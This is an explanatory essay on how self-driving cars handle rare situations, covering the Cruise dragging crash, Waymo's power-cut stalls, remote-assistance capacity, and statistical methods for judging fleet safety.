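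The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed GPT-4 over a network connection, it took 18.9 seconds on average, and the faster GPT-3.5 took 3.1. Suppose a car is 30 metres from something strange and can brake at 6 m/s². If it waits for an answer before braking, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at no more than 12 m/s for a 1.5-second wait, 8 m/s for 3.1 seconds, or 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, for 18.9 seconds. Newer models such as DriveVA are faster but can still be too slow for a moving car.

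### Does the stated reason drive the action?

Newer systems put the reasoning inside the driving model. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that produces written reasoning as well as a trajectory. Its developers collected examples of such reasoning from human labellers and labelling software, used a language model to evaluate the driving model's reasoning, and tested the driving model in a vehicle.

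A sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model acted on it. If the training examples often pair "a pedestrian is waiting" with gentle braking, a network can learn to produce both from the same image without using the sentence to choose the braking. Engineers can test this by changing the sentence but not the image. If they change the sentence to "the road is clear" and the trajectory stays the same, the sentence wasn't controlling the car. If the trajectory changes, an error in the sentence can make the car drive incorrectly.

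A separate monitor has a related problem, because it looks for things that should confuse a machine, and the machine may fail for other reasons. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. Their language model flagged 86% of the distracting objects that people considered confusing. But the arm failed about 30% of the time with no distracting object present, often by reaching for an empty part of the table, and reasoning about the scene would not have predicted those failures.

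### Why stopping is not always safe

A chess program doesn't need any of this, because it always has a legal move until the game ends and the position doesn't change while it calculates. For a car, waiting is itself an action, and its consequences depend on where the car is.

The usual fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash, not minimize it. A stop in a parking space and a stop in a motorway lane could both qualify.

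Under the engineering standard SAE J3016, level 4 cars can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while level 3 cars need a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane until remote staff answer, when a human driver would not pause there. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

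Remote assistance can prevent an unnecessary stop or end one. The car sends a question, and a person looks at the camera images and answers. This helps only if the car detects that it needs help, the connection works, somebody is free, and the answer is right. In the Austin school bus case the person's answer was wrong, and in Cruise's best-known crash the car did not detect that it needed help.

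### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Koopman used two reports commissioned by Cruise, one of them heavily redacted, to reconstruct what happened next.

The light turned green, and the Cruise car and the Nissan pulled away. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, while she was still in the lane. She did leave it in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account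 for the possibility that the two might hit each other.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. The Cruise car held its speed and then gently accelerated, while its software lost track of her. About two seconds after the first impact, she entered the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. If the car had braked at that moment, it would not have hit her. The software sent the brake command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. A front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

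A twentieth of a second later, the car set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software had recorded a side collision, and moving out of traffic is reasonable after a minor one. The fallback did what its designers intended, but it relied on the same faulty picture of the scene that had made it necessary.

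Staying still required much less understanding. With the made-up penalties from the earlier planning example, the car should stay where it is if the chance that somebody is underneath is more than about 1 in 1,000. This car had just braked for an object that its software assumed might be a person.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for them after any collision. He suggests that Cruise might have chosen otherwise because it had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

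Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to demand that the car keep track of the woman in such a crash. The exact sequence was hard to foresee, but the general rule suggested earlier, that people still exist when the car can't see them, would have applied here.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said this was partly because it had failed to tell the department about the dragging when they met the morning after it happened. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and General Motors shut down its robotaxi operations.

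### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day.

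But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, too many cars sent requests at once. Waymo (2026) says in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

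Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and that in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars there. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

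The surge that stalled the cars also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo, so emergency workers had to wait to get stalled cars out of the way.

### When every car needs help at once

A company can run remote assistance with few staff because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and ten staff members each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The staff can handle 20 requests a minute and receive about 13 on average. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about 3% of minutes, and the staff soon catch up.

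Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask a question after every ten minutes of driving. With no delays, that would be 80 questions a minute, four times what the staff can answer. A waiting car asks nothing new, so the queue stops growing once questions arrive at 20 a minute. If $N$ is the number of cars, $D$ the driving time between questions, $W$ the wait for an answer and $\mu$ the number of answers per minute, then

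$$\frac{N}{D + W} = \mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \frac{800}{20} - 10 = 30 \text{ minutes}$$

At any moment, 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to 10 minutes, but 400 cars would still be waiting. These figures are invented and much worse than what happened in San Francisco, but they show why a small reserve of staff helps little when the same problem affects every car.

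Growth can hide the problem. With ten times as many cars, independent questions arrive more evenly, and the typical minute-to-minute variation falls from about 27% of the average to 9%. A company could then reasonably keep a smaller reserve per car, which would work well until the next event that affected the whole fleet.

The event that confuses the cars can also cut them off from human help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency workers after an earthquake or during a fire. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests rather than lost connections. In a worse disaster, the cars might not be able to reach anyone for help.

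Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). This seems mostly right, because the cars could cross dark junctions. But engineers had also programmed them to wait until they got a reply, a sensible rule for one car that works badly when hundreds are waiting. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car's question separately.

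Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send questions less often. This should help in the next power cut, but a flood or a faulty software update would lead cars to send different questions. A more general safeguard is to program every car to do something reasonable when it gets no answer, such as leaving the junction and parking. The Cruise crash shows, however, that a car must first confirm that nobody is in its way.

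Smith wants companies and local officials to plan for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. When the city's supervisors asked Waymo in March 2026 how many remote operators it has for each car, the company declined to tell them. They would need that number to judge how large a surge Waymo could handle.

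## How can readiness for rare situations be measured?

A company can't directly observe how its cars will handle situations they haven't faced yet. The simplest substitute is to compare deaths per mile for driverless cars and human drivers. If driverless cars are involved in fewer, they presumably handle most rare situations well enough. But traffic deaths are so rare that the comparison takes an enormous amount of driving.

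### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving it would take. Their benchmark is the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a death occurs in any given mile with probability $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than human drivers, the test must be so long that a car exactly as dangerous as they are would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

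$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

In 2016 this looked impractical, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to do it, and Google had 55 self-driving cars.

Waymo's safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. An earlier edition covered the period through December 2025. In the four areas that both editions include, the cars drove 92 million miles in the six months between those dates, or about half a million a day. At that rate, Waymo would have reached 275 million miles about a week after the end of June.

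But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies during the test. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

Showing that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers can take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate is 20% lower, a test would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Waymo's recent pace, driving that far would take about 60 years.

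*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters most for a very safe car. For a car with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles. That can't be right, because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The 275 million figure doesn't rely on the normal distribution, so the objection doesn't affect it.

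### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

The *Los Angeles Times* article "L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes" (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo and says the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was one of at least six vehicles in a collision that killed one person.
- In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Another car then hit the rider and drove away. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its car was yielding to a pedestrian.
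- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo.

The Dallas crash came after the June cut-off, and Waymo's total doesn't include Dallas. That leaves two deaths in 271.3 million miles. With the 1.09 benchmark, Waymo can be only about 57% confident that its cars are no worse than human drivers.

The human figure includes many drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out crashes that weren't Waymo's fault would be fair only if the comparison left out those drivers too.

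The 1.09 benchmark is also too strict. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars, while the calculation above counts it against only Waymo's miles. A better benchmark is how often a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives figures that work out at 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in four urban areas. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes instead of two. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence just misses the usual 95% standard. This calculation is rough because the human figures come from earlier years and a different mix of streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare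 deaths.

### What software updates do to the calculation

The formula is valid only if $F$ stays the same for the whole test, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its total includes miles driven with every release since driverless service began, although more than a third of the miles in the four older areas were driven in the first half of 2026.

Suppose Waymo counted only the miles driven since its latest release, and each release lasted eight weeks. At half a million miles a day, the cars would drive about 28 million miles per release. If a release were twice as dangerous as human drivers, by the 1.09 benchmark, there would still be a 54% chance of no deaths in those eight weeks. To reach 275 million miles on unchanged software, Waymo would have to stop updating its cars for about 18 months, leaving known faults uncorrected.

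Miles driven on earlier software releases still provide some evidence about the current one, because most of the software carries over. But they provide no evidence about faults introduced later, such as the school-bus error that came with an August 2025 release.

Waymo defends combining data from its software releases by noting that researchers also combine versions of automatic emergency braking, often from several manufacturers. This is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect so far, but it doesn't establish that next month's release is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case for that.

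### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful figures on injuries far sooner. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
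| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, which is still far below 58.

Waymo's cars were also in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries compared with an expected 169. A stationary car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, although over-cautious braking may also contribute to these crashes.

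The figures for human drivers come from police records, which omit many crashes. Waymo corrects the injury benchmark using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The company also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly figures for human driving.

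### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues instead started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They also excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. For each one, three researchers read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

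Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

| Area | Waymo's comparison (injury crashes) | IIHS (all police-reportable crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
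| Austin | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | −87% | Not studied |

The Austin figure in the IIHS study means very little, since it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. The gap in San Francisco is partly because Waymo's column counts only crashes with injuries, and for those the IIHS study also finds a large reduction there, of about 76%. The human benchmarks also differ. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS uses the whole urban area, including Oakland. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable.

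The study's main weakness is that judging whether someone would have called the police is subjective. The study is also a preprint, it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, and its data ends before Waymo began offering freeway rides. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could have been injured. The benchmark includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a self-driving car can beat the average without matching an attentive driver.

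Fifty million miles is also too little driving to tell us much about crashes with the road users who are hardest to predict. Waymo's cars had one qualifying crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The estimated crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. Waymo's newer and larger dataset is much more encouraging. It has nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

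Nobody can make a similar comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish enough mileage data. Crash counts can mislead without mileage. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Its driverless mileage in Los Angeles rose more than sixfold, so crashes per mile fell by about half, though part of that drop came from a 2025 rule change that let companies stop reporting very minor crashes. IIHS's president warns in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system can't continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

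### Why a safe average can hide a dangerous weakness

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, yet they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. These facts are compatible because a crash rate adds up many different situations:

$$\text{crashes per million miles} = \sum_s f_s\, q_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often the car meets situation $s$ in a million miles, and $q_s$ is the probability that it crashes when it does. If $f_s$ is small, even a very high $q_s$ barely changes the total.

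Waymo reported 11 incidents in which its cars entered closed lanes over 40 days in the autumn of 2026. At half a million miles a day, its cars would have driven about 20 million miles in that time and had about 14 injury crashes at their usual rate. If one in every hundred closed-lane entries injured somebody, 11 entries would add 0.11 injury crashes on average, an increase of less than 1%. Even that increase would not appear in Waymo's published comparison, which leaves out freeways.

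The people working in the closed lane need to know how often a car that reaches a closure drives into it. Waymo's cars drove into 11% of the closures they reached in those 40 days if they reached 100, but only about 0.1% if they reached 10,000. Neither safety comparison includes the number of closures, so either rate fits the published crash rates.

The average can also worsen quickly if a rare situation becomes common. If a company expands onto freeways, its cars will meet many more closures, and a power cut can leave hundreds of cars at junctions without working traffic lights within an hour. Readiness for rare situations therefore depends mainly on the value of $q_s$ for each situation, which can't be read from a crash rate.

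### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can measure $q_s$ only for situations they have thought of. The international standard ISO 21448 addresses the situations they haven't. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because the software works as designed but the design can't handle the scene. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers should find the unknown hazardous situations, correct the known ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

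But how can anyone tell how much is still unknown? The Good–Turing rule gives a partial answer. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next event will be of a type nobody has recorded:

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of events recorded so far, and $N_1$ is how many of them belong to a type seen exactly once.

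Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 odd events, and 120 of them were the only one of their type. An event picked at random from the list has a 12% chance of being one of those 120, which means it would have been new to the company if it had happened after all the others. So about 12% of further odd events should be of a new type.

If the cars met an odd event every 10,000 miles, they would meet a new type of event about every 83,000 miles. A fleet driving half a million miles a day would then meet about six new types daily.

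The rule assumes that events are independent and that each type's probability stays the same from one event to the next. Both assumptions can fail in driving. When seven cars enter the same badly marked closure, a type that would have appeared once appears seven times, which lowers $N_1$ and makes the list look more complete than it is. Starting service in a snowy city changes the probabilities of many types, so the old list no longer gives a good estimate.

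The company also has to notice the events. If a car drives normally past something strange without flagging it, that event never gets onto the list.

The result also depends on how engineers define a type. A man in a dinosaur costume counts as a new type if costumes are counted separately, but not if "person in the road" is a single type. Engineers can make the estimate almost as low or as high as they like by changing the categories, so they should fix the categories before they count. A sensible rule is to treat two events as different types if they require different responses from the car.

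The rule estimates how often something new will turn up but not how dangerous it will be. A fleet that meets six new types of situation a day may handle nearly all of them by slowing down.

### Making rare events happen sooner

Instead of waiting for rare events, engineers can produce them in simulation. In accelerated testing, the simulated drivers behave dangerously much more often than real ones do, and the software corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of an encounter $x$, $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and the test includes $n$ encounters, the estimated crash rate per encounter is

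$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If one driver in 100,000 cuts in dangerously, and the car crashes in 5% of those cases, real roads would produce one crash in every two million encounters. If the simulation makes one driver in ten cut in dangerously, it will produce one crash in every 200 encounters. Each simulated crash is counted as one ten-thousandth of a crash, so the estimated rate is still one in two million, but the test needs only a ten-thousandth as many encounters.

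Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the most informative moments. They removed uneventful moments from the training to concentrate on critical ones. They also tested a real automated car on a track in simulated traffic.

This method can make a test thousands of times shorter, but it still requires knowing the real frequency $p(x)$. If the test assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen once in 100,000 encounters when they really happen once in 20,000, the estimated crash rate will be five times too low. And an event that the simulator can't represent will never occur in the test, however long it runs.

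Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that in simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides useful evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for more to happen. But the set contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

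In 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, a neural network that generates driving scenes for simulation. Such a model is especially useful for testing combinations. If engineers list 30 elements, such as an officer's signal, a passing lorry and a failed traffic light, there are 4,060 possible groups of three to test. The engineers don't have to foresee that a lorry will hide the officer at the wrong moment, as long as both are on the list. However, a generator doesn't reliably show how often each scene occurs, and the people in its scenes may behave more sensibly than real people do.

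Datasets of unusual recorded scenes, such as Waymo's WOD-E2E, are more realistic than simulations but contain far fewer situations. They also become less informative once developers train on similar scenes. A stricter test would be to remove a whole type of event from the training data, such as every scene with an animal in the road, and then test the software on that type. The failure rate on omitted types gives some idea of how the software will handle a type that nobody has recorded.

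### Will more data cover the rare cases?

In *Autonomy 2.0*, Jain, Del Pero and colleagues at the ride-hailing company Lyft (2021) blame slow progress in self-driving on planners whose rules people write by hand and must keep adding to for new situations. They wanted to train the whole system on recordings of human driving and test it in a simulator built from the same recordings. They thought that capturing rare events would probably take hundreds of millions of miles of data, which ordinary cars with cheap cameras could collect. Engineers would then only have to retrain the system. The paper leaves open how to detect cases that have never occurred before.

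In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that nobody can list all the strange things that happen on a road, so training data will always miss something. His example is a parade. People who have never driven up to one can see the crowd and decide to wait, while software trained on individual pedestrians may not recognise what is happening. Marcus wrote this in August 2023, soon after California had allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. A driverless car had just got stuck in wet concrete, and he called it "insane" to expand without a solution to such cases.

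The list of odd events may never end, as Marcus argues, and more data can still help, as Jain and colleagues argue. Suppose the number of known types grows with the square root of the number of odd events recorded, and a company has found 240 types in its first 1,000 events. About 12% of new odd events will then be of an unknown type. After 100,000 events, the company will have found 2,400 types, and the share will be only 1.2%. The share keeps falling even though the list never ends. Whether it falls fast enough depends on how dangerous the remaining events are.

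Events since 2023 support parts of both views. Cruise's driverless service ended within months of Marcus's warning, after a crash whose exact sequence of events its staff thought it unrealistic to plan for. Waymo expanded greatly and still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which counts against Marcus's claim that expanding without solving the problem was bound to go badly. But its cars still depend on remote staff in difficult situations, which he also criticised.

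Waymo's success isn't clear support for *Autonomy 2.0* either. The company relies on lidar, detailed maps and separate safety checks, whereas *Autonomy 2.0* considers expensive sensors an obstacle to growth. Waymo's best-documented failures also don't fit the idea that self-driving cars mainly need more data about rare events. School buses and lane closures are common, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 260 million miles before the closed-lane incidents of October. Several failures came from conflicting goals, which more data wouldn't necessarily fix.

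The Dallas crash is a small test of both views because it resembled the Cruise crash. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo was travelling at about 24 miles per hour when it detected a man about 46 metres ahead, entering the road from the far side. It began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV then hit the man and threw him about 9 metres, into the side of the Waymo. The Waymo had by then slowed to about 5 miles per hour, and it stopped at once. The Cruise car, by contrast, had sped up while a pedestrian was still in its lane.

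The Waymo slowed down for a man in the road, which made the second impact much gentler than it would have been at 24 miles per hour, although he later died. The car didn't need to predict that the SUV would hit him. The speeds and distances come from Waymo, and a single crash can't show how its cars usually respond. The man also hit the rear of the car's left side, so a slightly different path might have put him in front of its wheels.
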